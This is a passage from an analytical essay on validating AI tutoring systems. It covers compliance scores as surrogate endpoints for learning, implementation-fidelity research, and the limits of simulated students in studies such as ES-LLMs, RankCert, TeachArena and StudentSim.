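Kane built on the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that validity depends on how a score is interpreted and used, not on the test itself. The same 95% compliance score can be good evidence that a tutor seldom gives hints before a student attempts a problem, but poor evidence that it will raise a school's results. Messick also held that the consequences of using a score are relevant to its validity. If developers respond to a compliance score by making their tutors refuse more requests for help, that matters to whether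 schools should use the score to choose a tutor.

### Why a correlation with learning is not enough

An evaluator might hope to bypass the premises by checking whether students learn more when their tutor complies more. If they do, compliance seems a reasonable stand-in for learning.

A cancer trial that measures how long patients live can take more than a decade, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier measurement that can replace survival. Compliance would be a surrogate for learning, and it can fail in the same ways as surrogate endpoints in medicine.

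Suppose half of a tutor's students are strong and half are weak. The tutor's policy is "attempt before hint". When it asks strong students for an attempt, they usually make one. Weak students often say that they have no idea, and the tutor then gives them a hint anyway, which breaks the rule. After a term, the developer changes the code so that the tutor can never give a hint before an attempt. The numbers are invented:

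| Students | Adherence before | Learning gain before | Adherence after | Learning gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 12 points | 100% | 12 points |
| Weak | 40% | 4 points | 100% | 3 points |
| Average | 65% | 8 points | 100% | 7.5 points |

Before the change, each extra percentage point of adherence was associated with 0.16 more points of learning, or (12 − 4) ÷ (90 − 40). Extending that line to 100% adherence predicts a gain of 13.6 points for everyone, but the actual average falls to 7.5. The strong students do as well as before, but some weak students now get stuck because they have no attempt to offer and get no hint to help them make one.

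The correlation arose because students' existing skill affected both adherence and learning. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe the same pattern in medicine. Low-risk patients tend to do well on both the surrogate measure and survival, so the two correlate even if a treatment's effect on one is unrelated to its effect on the other. Researchers can adjust for measured differences between patients, but not for differences they don't know about.

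### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice wrote his conditions for the time until a patient has some event, such as a relapse. Adapted to tutors, with *L* for the learning gain, *C* for the compliance score and *Z* for the version of the tutor a student uses, they are:

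- Compliance predicts learning: P(*L* | *C*) ≠ P(*L*).
- Among students with the same compliance score, the version of the tutor makes no further difference: P(*L* | *C*, *Z*) = P(*L* | *C*).
- A change of version that alters compliance also alters the average learning gain.

The vertical bar means "given". In the invented example, compliance predicts learning before the change, but at high compliance, learning still depends on the version. A student with 90% adherence under the old version was a strong student who gained 12 points, while students with 100% adherence under the new version gained 7.5 on average. The average gain changed along with compliance, as the third condition requires, but in the wrong direction.

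*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of the second condition. Researchers fit a regression that predicts the outcome from both the treatment and the surrogate, then check whether the treatment's coefficient falls to zero. Even in a randomised trial, this test cannot establish that the surrogate causes the outcome. A trial of two tutors would randomise which tutor each student gets, but not how often the tutor follows its policy with that student, so the student's existing skill could affect both compliance and learning.

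The second condition is also very demanding, because the surrogate must account for the treatment's entire effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "probably unrealistic", and the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

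### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and colleagues favour using many randomised trials to test whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the final outcome most.

One analysis covered 12 trials and 11,955 patients with operable breast cancer. The surrogate was a complete response, meaning that drug treatment before surgery had left no detectable tumour. Patients with a complete response had later events such as relapse or death at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on the response rate accounted for only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on those later events (R² = 0.03). Researchers therefore could not use the response rate to predict which drug would work better in the long run, even though doctors could use a complete response to judge a patient's outlook.

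Some surrogates closely track the outcome they stand in for. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for one type of early breast cancer, the effect on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But a surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of ten trials found that effects on the time before the disease progressed accounted for 98% of the variation in effects on survival, while a more recent analysis of 22 trials found 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after the cancer progressed may weaken such links.

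A comparable test for AI tutors would need a set of randomised trials, each comparing two versions of a tutor on both compliance and learning. Adak and colleagues found ten studies of human learning, but did not average the effects because the studies differed so much in their subjects, students, length and tests. A link between compliance and learning that held for one generation of tutors could also weaken in the next, or once teachers began to respond to compliance scores. If a teacher gave extra lessons to every student whose tutor had broken its rules, those students might catch up, and compliance would seem not to matter.

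In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate and harms the patient. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues recount how a drug was approved because it reduced dangerous irregular heartbeats, which go along with deaths from heart disease. Later trials found that the drug increased those deaths. They list three ways this "surrogate paradox" can arise, and all three could occur with tutors:

- The treatment does harm by another route. A strict tutor may get more attempts from students but annoy them so much that they practise less.
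- Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as existing skill does in the invented example.
- The treatment improves the surrogate for some people and the outcome for others. Enforcing a rule may mainly change how the tutor treats weak students, while the students who benefit from attempting first are the strong ones.

They also warn that the risk can differ between groups of patients. In the invented example, weak students lose a quarter of their gain, but an evaluator who looks only at the average would see a drop of about 6%.

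### What schools have learned about fidelity

Education researchers have studied a similar question with human teachers. Implementation fidelity is the degree to which people deliver a programme as its developers intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* argues that properly judging a programme's contribution to outcomes requires measuring how faithfully people delivered it. Helping to interpret learning outcomes is also one of the best uses of a compliance score. If a tutor followed its policy on 30% of occasions and its students learned nothing, the result is weak evidence against the policy, because the students hardly experienced it.

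A widely cited scheme from 1998 divides fidelity into adherence to the design, the amount delivered, the quality of delivery, participants' response, and whether the features that distinguish the programme from the alternative are present. Researchers mostly measure adherence. A slide presentation from CBER (2018), a research centre at the University of Connecticut, reports on a review of 111 implementation studies. Of those that measured fidelity, 59.5% measured adherence and only 14.4% measured participants' response, the closest of the five to whether students take up help.

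Reviews are mixed on whether fidelity predicts outcomes. *Using Implementation Fidelity to Aid in Interpreting Program Impacts* (Hill and Erickson, 2019) found that the level of fidelity was related to student outcomes in trials that randomised whole groups, such as schools. But the relationship seems to level off. *Why Evidence-Backed Programs Might Fall Short in Your School* (Hill, 2021), which describes Hill and Erickson's review of 72 studies, reports that programmes with low fidelity had few positive effects, while those with moderate and high fidelity tended to have effects of similar size. If the same is true of AI tutors, raising adherence from 30% to 70% could matter much more than raising it from 90% to 99%.

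Reading programmes show a weaker pattern. The Iowa Reading Research Center's *Research Article of the Month* (2024) summarises van Dijk, Lane and Gage's review of 50 studies. Of the relationships the studies reported between adherence and reading outcomes, 24% were positive, 3% negative, 41% not statistically significant and 29% unclear. When measures combined adherence with quality of delivery, 41% of the relationships were positive. A small study can easily miss a real relationship, so a non-significant result does not prove that fidelity is irrelevant. The positive results do not prove that fidelity improves reading either, because a well-run school may both follow a programme more closely and teach better in general. This is the same problem as with the strong students in the invented example.

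Two randomised trials avoid that problem by comparing strict delivery with planned adaptation. Kim, Burkhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of structured teacher adaptations to an evidence-based summer literacy program*, randomly assigned 27 high-poverty elementary schools either to follow a summer reading programme's earlier procedures or to let teams of teachers extend and modify them within set limits. Students in the schools that adapted scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in reading comprehension. Relyea, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-Based Implementation of Structured Adaptations in an Online Third-Grade Content Literacy Intervention*, made a similar comparison with 95 teachers and 1,914 students. Students in the adaptation group scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in science reading comprehension and 0.09 higher in background knowledge of science.

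These trials are evidence against the assumption that following every procedure exactly gives the best results. They don't show that teachers can ignore a programme's design, since fidelity to the core components was high in both groups in the 2017 trial. The teachers who adapted the programme also worked in teams with extra structure, which may explain part of the gain. For an AI tutor, the trials suggest separating the core of a policy from the details that may vary. If a compliance score counts every departure as a failure, both good and bad adaptations lower it.

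Defenders of fidelity can point to another randomised study by James Kim and colleagues, which Hill describes. Teachers who followed a reading programme closely for a year and then adapted it got better results than both those who kept following it closely and those who adapted it from the start. Strict compliance may therefore be a good way to begin. This finding is hard to apply to AI because the teachers presumably learned something from their year of close practice, whereas a language model with a fixed prompt does not learn from following it.

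### Four kinds of validity

A study that supports one of the five premises can still be flawed. Researchers distinguish four kinds of validity, each concerning a different kind of mistake.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. A "Socratic teaching" score that counts question marks has low construct validity, because a question can reveal the answer.

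Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the tutor, rather than something else, caused a difference. If students choose whether to use a tutor and the keenest ones do, their higher marks may reflect their keenness. Random assignment solves this problem unless too many students drop out of one group.

External validity is how far a result holds for other students, subjects, settings and versions of the tutor. A tutor that helps university students with chemistry may not help nine-year-olds with fractions. The result may not even hold for the same product a few months later if the company has replaced the underlying language model.

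Statistical-conclusion validity is how well the data justify a claim about whether, and how strongly, two things are related. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a trial has 30 students in each group. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the trial would miss the effect about 88% of the time, so a non-significant result would not show that the tutor is useless. An evaluator can also find a relationship that doesn't exist. If they test 20 compliance scores against learning, they should expect one to pass the 5% threshold by chance, even if none of the 20 is related to learning.

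## Simulations driven by student logs

Trials with students are slow and expensive, and a new way of teaching is often no better than the old one. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) gives these as reasons to estimate, before running a study, whether a different teaching strategy would improve learning. One way to try this is trace-driven simulation, in which the tutor responds to events from recorded student data or from synthetic students fitted to such data. A single simulation can produce both a compliance score and an apparent learning gain, so it is easy to mistake the simulation for evidence of both compliance and learning.

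### From logs to a simulated gain

A typical simulation has six steps:

1. A researcher takes logs from an existing tutoring system. They record which problems each student saw, what the student answered and when the student asked for a hint.
2. A program fits a model of learning to the logs. With Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, it looks for the initial mastery, learning, guess and slip rates that make the recorded answers most likely.
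3. Another program generates synthetic students who learn, guess and slip at these rates. The researcher can also give the students habits, such as asking for a hint before trying.
4. The tutor teaches the synthetic students, problem by problem.
5. After each of the tutor's actions, a check records which rules applied and whether the tutor followed them.
6. The researcher compares mastery at the start and end of each session and averages the differences.

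"Mastery" in the last step can mean either the synthetic student's true state, which the simulation tracks, or the tutor's estimate of that state, which depends on the student's answers. The estimate can rise while the true state stays the same.

The logs also can't show how much a new tutor's hints would teach, because they come from students who used a different system and never saw those hints. Researchers who simulate learning have to assume the size of that effect. Some simulations avoid the assumption by feeding the tutor the recorded answers unchanged. This is enough to check whether the tutor follows a rule, but it can't measure learning gains, because the recorded answers stay the same whatever the tutor does.

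### ES-LLMs: full compliance and a smaller gain

In March 2026 Kadir published a simulation of this kind for ES-LLMs, the rule-governed tutor in which ordinary code chooses each action and a language model only words it. The baseline for comparison was a single language model working from a prompt. Kadir based the synthetic students on 2017 logs from ASSISTments, a free online tutoring system for school mathematics. The 2,400 simulated runs used four types of student, including those with high mastery and those who "game" the tutor by trying to get answers out of it without doing the work.

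| | ES-LLMs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the teaching rules | 100% | 62.4% |
| Average number of hints | 0.44 | 6.8 |
| Average gain in simulated mastery (mastery runs from 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The tutor that never broke a rule produced the smaller gain. Kadir calls this the "Mastery Gain Paradox" and attributes it to over-assistance. On this interpretation, the baseline gave so many hints that its students performed well in the session without learning as much as its gain of 0.70 suggests, and the rules worked as intended.

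The same numbers could also mean that the rules reduced learning. ES-LLMs refuses hints before an attempt and caps how many a student can have, so some students may have learned less because they didn't get help they needed. If so, the 0.40 should concern the designers.

### What a correct answer is worth after a hint

Kadir's reading depends on a real weakness in how student models treat help. Suppose a student model puts a student's mastery at 0.4, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and the student then answers correctly. The revised estimate is

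(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

This formula has no term for hints, so the estimate rises to 0.75 whether the student solved the problem alone or copied the answer from the tutor's last message. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.98, even before the model adds anything for learning from practice. ES-LLMs moves on to the next problem at 0.95, so a student could reach that threshold by copying three answers.

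Designers can treat an answer that follows a hint in other ways, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

| How the student model treats a correct answer after a hint | Mastery estimate, starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Like any other correct answer | 0.75 |
| As an answer that 90% of students without the skill would also get right, given the hint | 0.40 |
| As a wrong answer, because the student asked for help | 0.08 |

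In the middle row, the hint gives so much away that students with and without the skill are equally likely to succeed, so a correct answer doesn't change the estimate. The bottom row shows the usual convention. Wang and Heffernan (2011) explain in *The "Assistance" Model* that standard knowledge tracing uses only a student's first response to a question and marks a request for a hint as wrong. This prevents the inflation but treats a student who wanted one small hint the same as a student who had no idea.

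Wang and Heffernan analyzed data from 200 eighth-graders who used ASSISTments in 2009. After students got a question right on the first attempt without a hint, they got the next one right 74% of the time. When they used every available hint before answering correctly on the first attempt, the figure was 39%. A student model that gives both kinds of answer the same credit will overrate the students who relied on hints.

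Despite these figures, the hints may still have taught students something. Students who ask for every hint are probably weaker, and might have done even worse on the next question without the hints. Students who used all the hints but made two to five attempts got the next question right 48% of the time. Wang and Heffernan suggest that alternating between hints and attempts may be a better way to learn, but more persistent students may also have both made more attempts and known more.

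Inflation is therefore a plausible explanation for at least part of the baseline's 0.70. The Turkish experiment, in which students solved more practice problems with GPT-4 and then did worse without it, makes this explanation more plausible. But neither finding shows how much of the 0.30 difference between the two simulated tutors is due to inflation, or which tutor's students would have done better on an unaided test.

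### Why the simulation cannot choose between the readings

Using the synthetic students' true mastery instead of the tutor's estimate removes the inflation, but the result then depends on how much the researcher assumed a hint would teach.

In an invented example with two tutors and ten problems, one tutor gives a hint on seven problems and the other gives none. At the start, 20% of the synthetic students have mastered the skill. The rest have some chance of learning it from each problem, and the researcher has to decide whether a hint raises or lowers that chance.

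| Assumed chance of learning from each problem | Gain with the tutor that gives hints | Gain with the tutor that gives none |
|---|---|---|
| 15% with a hint, 5% without | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 5% with a hint, 15% without | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Under the first assumption, hints clear up misunderstandings, and the tutor that gives them does much better. Under the second, hints replace thinking that students would have learned from, and the other tutor does better. Each tutor behaves the same way in both rows, so its compliance score is also the same. Running the simulation more times would make the results more precise but wouldn't show which assumption is right.

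A closer fit to the logs would not fully solve this, because the original system did not give out hints at random. If students who took hints did worse afterwards, the hints may have taught them little, or weak students may have asked for more of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to assign help at random and then test students without it. Such a trial, with real students using ES-LLMs and the baseline, could show whether Kadir's reading or the alternative is right.

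Kadir acknowledges that the efficacy figures come from synthetic students with idealised learning parameters, and that real students make unpredictable slips and lose attention. He compares the simulation to a Phase I trial, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe, and calls for classroom studies to establish whether the tutor works. The study was also limited to single problems in basic mathematics, and its baseline was an ordinary prompted model, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap in adherence.

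### What the 100% covers

Code enforces the rules in ES-LLMs, so its 100% compliance is mainly a check that the code works. The baseline's 62.4% is more informative because nobody could have calculated it in advance.

Compliance scores also depend on whether they are based on the tutor's logged decisions or on the messages it sends. ES-LLMs logs its decisions and the rule checks on them. Suppose a student asks for help with the cobalt problem before trying it. The code denies the hint, but the language model writes, "I need to see you try first. Remember that the average has to lie between the two masses." A score based on the log would count this as a success, but a person reading the message would count a violation because the second sentence is a hint.

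The baseline makes no separate decision that could be logged, so its compliance can only be checked from its replies. If the 100% comes from decisions and the 62.4% from replies, the two percentages measure different things. A fair comparison would apply the same check to both tutors' final replies. It would also help to know how often the replies from ES-LLMs depart from the logged decisions.

Some of the study's ratios don't match its averages either. Kadir reports that the baseline gave 12 times as many hints as ES-LLMs, but the averages were 6.8 and 0.44, a ratio of about 15. The study also reports that ES-LLMs was 3.3 times as efficient with hints, averaging 0.33 units of mastery gained per hint, but ES-LLMs' average gain divided by its average number of hints is 0.40 ÷ 0.44, or 0.91.

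The second discrepancy may not be a mistake, because the average of many ratios usually differs from the ratio of two averages. However, if 0.44 is the average number of hints per session, at least 56% of the sessions had no hints. Gain per hint is undefined for those sessions, so the average depends on how the researcher treats them, for example by leaving them out or counting them as zero. The measure also favours tutors that rarely help. The baseline raised mastery by 0.70 with 6.8 hints. A tutor that raised it by only 0.2 with one hint would be about twice as efficient.

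Kadir also had six human experts and a panel of six language models compare dialogues from the two tutors. The experts preferred ES-LLMs in 91.7% of cases, and the language models chose it in 79.2%. The experts rated ES-LLMs 4.70 for trust and explainability and the baseline 3.10. One pointed out that the baseline had called a completely wrong answer "close". On trivial problems such as 3 + 0, experts sometimes preferred the baseline, because ES-LLMs put students through unnecessary steps. These judgments are evidence that ES-LLMs is the better-behaved tutor, but they do not help explain the gap in mastery, because the experts judged what the tutors wrote and did not test any students.

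### When the tutor and the students share a theory

ES-LLMs uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to estimate what a student knows, and the synthetic students learn and answer according to the same model. This match is bound to make the tutor's estimates look accurate.

Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) discuss this circularity in their own work, *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*. LEA is a tutor for university courses that estimates a student's mental load and motivation and adjusts its help accordingly. The team first tested it in 14,143 interactions with synthetic students, whose internal states came from the same family of formulas LEA uses to infer them. A language model scored how appropriately LEA adapted its feedback and gave it 0.807 out of 1, just above the team's target.

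They then offered LEA to 41 students in a master's class on machine learning, eight of whom answered a survey. Only three of the eight agreed that the tutor had adapted appropriately when they said they were unsure. One student described pasting LEA's own text back into the chat to get the conversation moving. By contrast, the simulation underrated LEA's quizzes. It scored the questions below target for how well they matched the course, but all eight students thought they matched it well.

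The survey covered eight students, most of whom had used the tutor only once or twice, so it cannot establish how good LEA is. Their ratings also use a different scale from the model's scores. The survey is still useful because it revealed problems that the synthetic students could not raise, such as encouragement that felt disconnected from the conversation. The team also found a bug that repeated quiz questions, which the simulation had not modelled.

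Using a different learner model from the tutor's would avoid this circularity, but the result may then depend on which model the researcher picks. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) measured this dependence by fitting five models of learning to 590,056 answers from 5,000 users of an online learning platform. All five met a preset standard for predicting new answers. Kadir then used them to simulate eight teaching policies, each limited to the same number of tutoring actions. Pairs of models ranked the same policy best 27% to 46% of the time, depending on the subject area, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

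Models' accuracy at predicting answers was only weakly related to their agreement with other models on the best policy, with a correlation of 0.14 between the two rankings. This is not very surprising, because predicting the next answer in a log is a different task from predicting what would happen under a different teaching policy. Simulating 300 students instead of 30 reduced random noise, but the models still disagreed.

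The scenarios were designed to produce some of this disagreement. In a quarter of them, the leading policies were nearly tied, and in another quarter, the models ranked different policies first. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often simulators would disagree about two real tutors. But they do show that several models can fit the same logs acceptably and still rank different tutors first, which is reason enough to doubt a choice based on one model.

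The RankCert procedure selects a policy only if the choice passes several tests, including whether it holds up when any one learner model is left out. Otherwise it reports that the evidence is insufficient. It selected a policy in 48 of 1,280 settings. All 48 were designed to have a clear winner and had at least 120 simulated students. *PEARL* takes the simpler precaution of testing its trained tutor with more than one student simulator. A gain that holds up across simulators is more credible, although the simulators may all share the same mistake.

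### Scoring the simulated student's improvement

Other simulations score the tutor by what happens to the student, which comes closer to measuring learning than a rule check does. *TutorTest*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, starts with a simulated student who has a particular cognitive error and scores the tutor's policy by how much it helps the student overcome that error. In experiments on mathematics and language learning, TutorTest identified the better tutoring strategy 97% more often than the baseline methods did, in less than 1% of the time that human studies take.

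The 97% is a relative improvement, not an accuracy rate. If the baseline methods were right 45% of the time, TutorTest would be right about 89% of the time. Its scoring is clearly better than comparing a tutor's text with a reference answer, because a tutor can't do well merely by sounding like a teacher. But a tutor might correct a simulated student's error with an explanation that a real student would not understand. The paper calls its tasks "surrogate tasks", and like any surrogate measure, they need to be checked against real outcomes.

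*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches in a benchmark called TeachArena. Its tutoring part has 100 tasks in which a language model plays a student, following a hidden profile of what the student knows, which mistakes to expect and how the student tends to behave. A separate check rejects any of the simulated student's replies that do not fit the profile. Each conversation's score is weighted 35% on individual tutor replies, 40% on how the tutor adapts over the whole conversation and 25% on how the student changes.

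One task has an anxious student who thinks that a positive medical test means a 99% chance of having the disease. The test detects 99% of cases, but it also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people, and only 1% of people have the disease. Among 10,000 people, there would be 99 true positives and 495 false ones, so the chance is 99 ÷ 594, or one in six. In one conversation, the tutor got the student to count these cases, and the student worked out the one in six and explained why the rarity of the disease matters. The tutor then made two mistakes that a check of the final answer would not have revealed. It spelled out that most positive results are false, when it should have let the student conclude this, and it never tried the idea in a new context.

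TeachArena also deals directly with inflation. If the tutor reveals the full answer and the student then shows mastery, the improvement gets only 20% of the usual credit. After a partial hint, it gets 70%. The designers chose these percentages rather than measuring what students retain, but they are much more sensible than full credit.

Even so, the student's improvement has little influence on the overall ranking. Half of the learner-change score measures knowledge, and the rest measures self-monitoring and engagement. Change in knowledge makes up about 12.5% of the tutoring score and about 4% of the overall ranking, which averages the tutoring score with scores for teaching decisions and administrative work.

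The benchmark also tests transfer on 86 of the tasks. A weak language model first tries a question on the same skill. If it fails, it reads the tutoring conversation and tries a different question. Chen and colleagues leave the result out of the headline score because, they explain, it shows whether the conversation helps one particular model, not whether a person learned. Their caution is justified, since the model can see the whole conversation when it answers, whereas a student a week later has only what they remember.

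The same caution applies to the 25% for learner change, since that student is also a language model. Yet the paper's table comparing TeachArena with other benchmarks marks "learning outcome" as one of TeachArena's main targets. *AdaTutor* (2026), which uses simulated students to compare teaching strategies, states more plainly that its results "do not demonstrate human learning".

### Where simulation is strong

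Simulation is well suited to finding rare failures. Suppose a tutor gives away the answer in one out of every 1,000 sessions. A tester would need to sample about 3,000 ordinary sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the failure occurs only when a student has asked for a hint five times without making an attempt, a simulation can create that situation in every run. A violation found this way is useful even if the simulated student is crude, because the tutor gave a bad reply to a message that a real student could easily send.

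Simulation is also useful for catching regressions, which are faults that appear after a change to something that used to work. The company behind a tutor may replace the underlying language model, or a teacher may add a sentence to the prompt. The developer can run the same synthetic students through the old and new versions and compare the results. Adak and colleagues note that simulated learners allow repeatable interactions and counterfactual ones, where the same student goes through the same lesson with a different tutor. A real student can't provide that comparison, because what they learn from the first tutor affects how they do with the second.

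A fault in LEA shows how simple such a test can be. Rumble and colleagues built LEA for a machine-learning course and ran their simulation only on that course. When they set it up for a psychology course, it began writing quiz questions about Python code. A handful of simulated quizzes on the new course would probably have exposed the problem, even without a realistic simulated student.

Simulation also lets researchers compare how a tutor treats different kinds of student while holding everything else constant. ES-LLMs followed its rules with all four types of synthetic student, while the baseline's behaviour varied widely between them. In TeachArena, which used six student profiles, 15 of the 17 language models scored lowest with the student who cooperates but keeps asking for shortcuts or for confirmation of an answer. The average score was 0.702 with this student and 0.757 with the others.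 A developer could use that result to decide which conversations to read first and which students to recruit for a trial.

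## How closely simulated students resemble real ones

Adak and colleagues describe three ways a simulated student can resemble a real one. It can sound like one (surface plausibility), make the same mistakes (behavioural fidelity), or change as a real one would when the tutor does something different (interventional fidelity). In the cobalt problem, a simulated student that types "greater than the both of them" sounds like a real student and makes the same mistake. To compare two tutors, a researcher also has to know what this student would do after reading the full procedure and what it would do after a reminder that an average lies between the two masses.

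Only interventional fidelity bears directly on which tutor teaches better. Suppose real students score 60 on a test after lessons with tutor A and 50 after lessons with tutor B. One simulator overrates everyone by 20 points, so its students score 80 and 70. Those scores are unrealistic, but the 10-point difference between the tutors is correct. Another simulator gives students a score of 50 after lessons with either tutor. If all existing records come from tutor B, it matches them perfectly but wrongly makes the tutors look equally good.

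### Sounding like a student

Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored a sixth-grade student played by GPT-3.5. The conversations came from MathDial, a public collection of 2,861 dialogues about mathematics word problems. Teachers had rated 79% of these dialogues as typical of a sixth-grader. How well the lesson went may have partly influenced their ratings, since the student overcame its confusion in 83% of the "typical" dialogues and 43% of the others.

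In the interviews, ten of the 12 teachers said the simulated students were attentive. Eight said that some of their own students give up or go quiet when they are stuck, which the simulated ones did not do. "There was always a reattempt," one teacher recalled. Some simulated students dropped their solution as soon as the teacher questioned it, or suddenly showed far more knowledge than a moment before. Simulated students wrote 68% of the words in the dialogues. In the human conversations that the researchers used for comparison, students produced 12% to 34% of the words, although those were mathematics classes and language lessons, not one-to-one mathematics tutoring.

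GPT-3.5 is an old model, and later systems can be much more convincing. *BEAGLE* simulates beginners who are writing Python programs. A statistical model fitted to real students' logs, rather than the language model, determines when the simulated student plans, writes code or debugs. Separate code keeps the student from using concepts it is not supposed to know. An ordinary prompted model solved one task every time, in about six steps, while *BEAGLE*'s students solved it in 10% of runs and usually used nearly all of the 30 steps allowed.

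To test how realistic the simulated records looked, the researchers showed 71 people, from beginners to professionals, 12 animated records of code being written, half real and half simulated. The viewers classified 52.8% correctly, barely better than guessing, and experts did no better than beginners. Viewers judged most records to be real, including 62.2% of the real ones and 56.6% of the simulated ones.

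This is strong evidence that *BEAGLE*'s behaviour looks plausible on the surface. The evidence that it behaves like students in general is weaker, because the researchers fitted it to nine recorded sessions and compared most of the results with 23 others.

### Making the same mistakes

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated students with real ones message by message, using about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a mathematics learning platform. At each point in a chat, a language model read the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. The researchers then compared this message with the student's actual one on seven metrics that run from 0 to 1.

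The table gives results for three of the simulators: GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction to act as a student, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the real chats, and GPT-4.1 with a "cheat sheet" that summarizes how the student behaved in the same conversation the model is simulating.

| What the metric compares | Prompted GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned small model | GPT-4.1 with cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
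| Kind of message, such as an answer or a question | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Whether the answer is right or wrong | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| The specific error, where the real student made one | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Estimated change in the student's knowledge | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Meaning of the message | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Overlap in wording | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| How well the real tutor's next reply fits | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

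When a real student made an error, the prompted model made the same one about 2% of the time. No method without the cheat sheet reproduced more than 8% of students' errors. The prompted model was slightly better than the fine-tuned one at predicting whether an answer would be right, but mainly because it usually answered correctly, as the real students did.

The error metric is strict. A real student could easily have made a different mistake on another day, so even a perfect model of the student would score below 1. A simulator used to compare tutors may only need to make each mistake about as often as real students do. But a cheat sheet describing the student's errors raised the match to just 19%, so the difficulty of guessing the right mistake cannot fully explain the low scores.

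Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, attribute such failures to a "competence paradox". Developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. The model still has the rest of its knowledge, so its errors tend to be superficial departures from expert reasoning, not the result of a stable misunderstanding.

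Fine-tuning on real students' work helps more when that work is code. *ParaStudent* used records from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where students can resubmit their programs until they pass every automatic test. The researchers fine-tuned models on 6,911 submissions from one semester, then had them predict students' next submissions in another semester. On problems not in the training data, the share of tests that GPT-5's programs passed differed from the real student's share by an average of 58 percentage points, mostly because GPT-5's programs passed more tests than the students' did. For the better of the two fine-tuned models, the average difference was 27 points.

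All of these comparisons hold the tutor fixed. Even the knowledge metric in the mathematics study is based on the student's reply to the real tutor, so a high score does not show how the student would have replied to a different tutor.

### Changing when the tutor changes

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) varied the tutor's feedback to simulated students. For example, a student might work out 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The feedback could address this mistake, address a different mistake, or just say that the answer is wrong. The researchers reasoned that a simulated student that held the misconception should correct itself far more often after feedback about its actual mistake than after the other two kinds.

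Their Selective Flip Score measures this:

score = *F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*ɢ)

Here *F*ₜ is the share of wrong answers that the student corrects after targeted feedback, *F*ₘ the share after feedback on the wrong misconception, and *F*ɢ the share after generic feedback. The large model Llama 3.3 70B corrected 91%, 89% and 73% of its wrong answers to arithmetic problems under the three conditions, for a score of 0.10. The smaller Qwen3-4B corrected 94%, 93% and 92%, and scored close to zero. The pattern held across seven models. Any sign of disapproval seemed to prompt them to solve the problem properly.

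When a simulated student does not respond selectively, a tutor that misdiagnoses every mistake looks almost as good as one that diagnoses them all correctly. Training the simulators to respond selectively raised the score by up to 0.56, so the fault is not inherent in language models.

The test has two weaknesses. The researchers gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made consistent behaviour harder. They also decided what a faithful student should do without measuring what real students did. Many real students would find their own slip after hearing only "That's wrong, try again", so the ideal score is probably below 1. But it is much harder to believe that feedback on the wrong misconception would help real students almost as much as feedback on the right one.

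In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored behavioural fidelity and responsiveness to guidance separately. They simulated 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. For each subject, they first trained a small model on many students' records, then specialised a copy for each person.

| Chess simulator | Matches the player's actual move | Finds the recommended move after guidance |
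|---|---|---|
| Maia2, a program that predicts human moves | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 23% | 72% |
| StudentSim | 52% | 91% |

Maia2 imitated the players fairly well but cannot read a tutor's explanation, so it achieved its 27% without guidance. GPT-5.4 followed explanations but imitated the players poorly. StudentSim did best on both measures in all three subjects, though it only narrowly beat GPT-5.4 at predicting mathematics students' answers, 64% to 61%.

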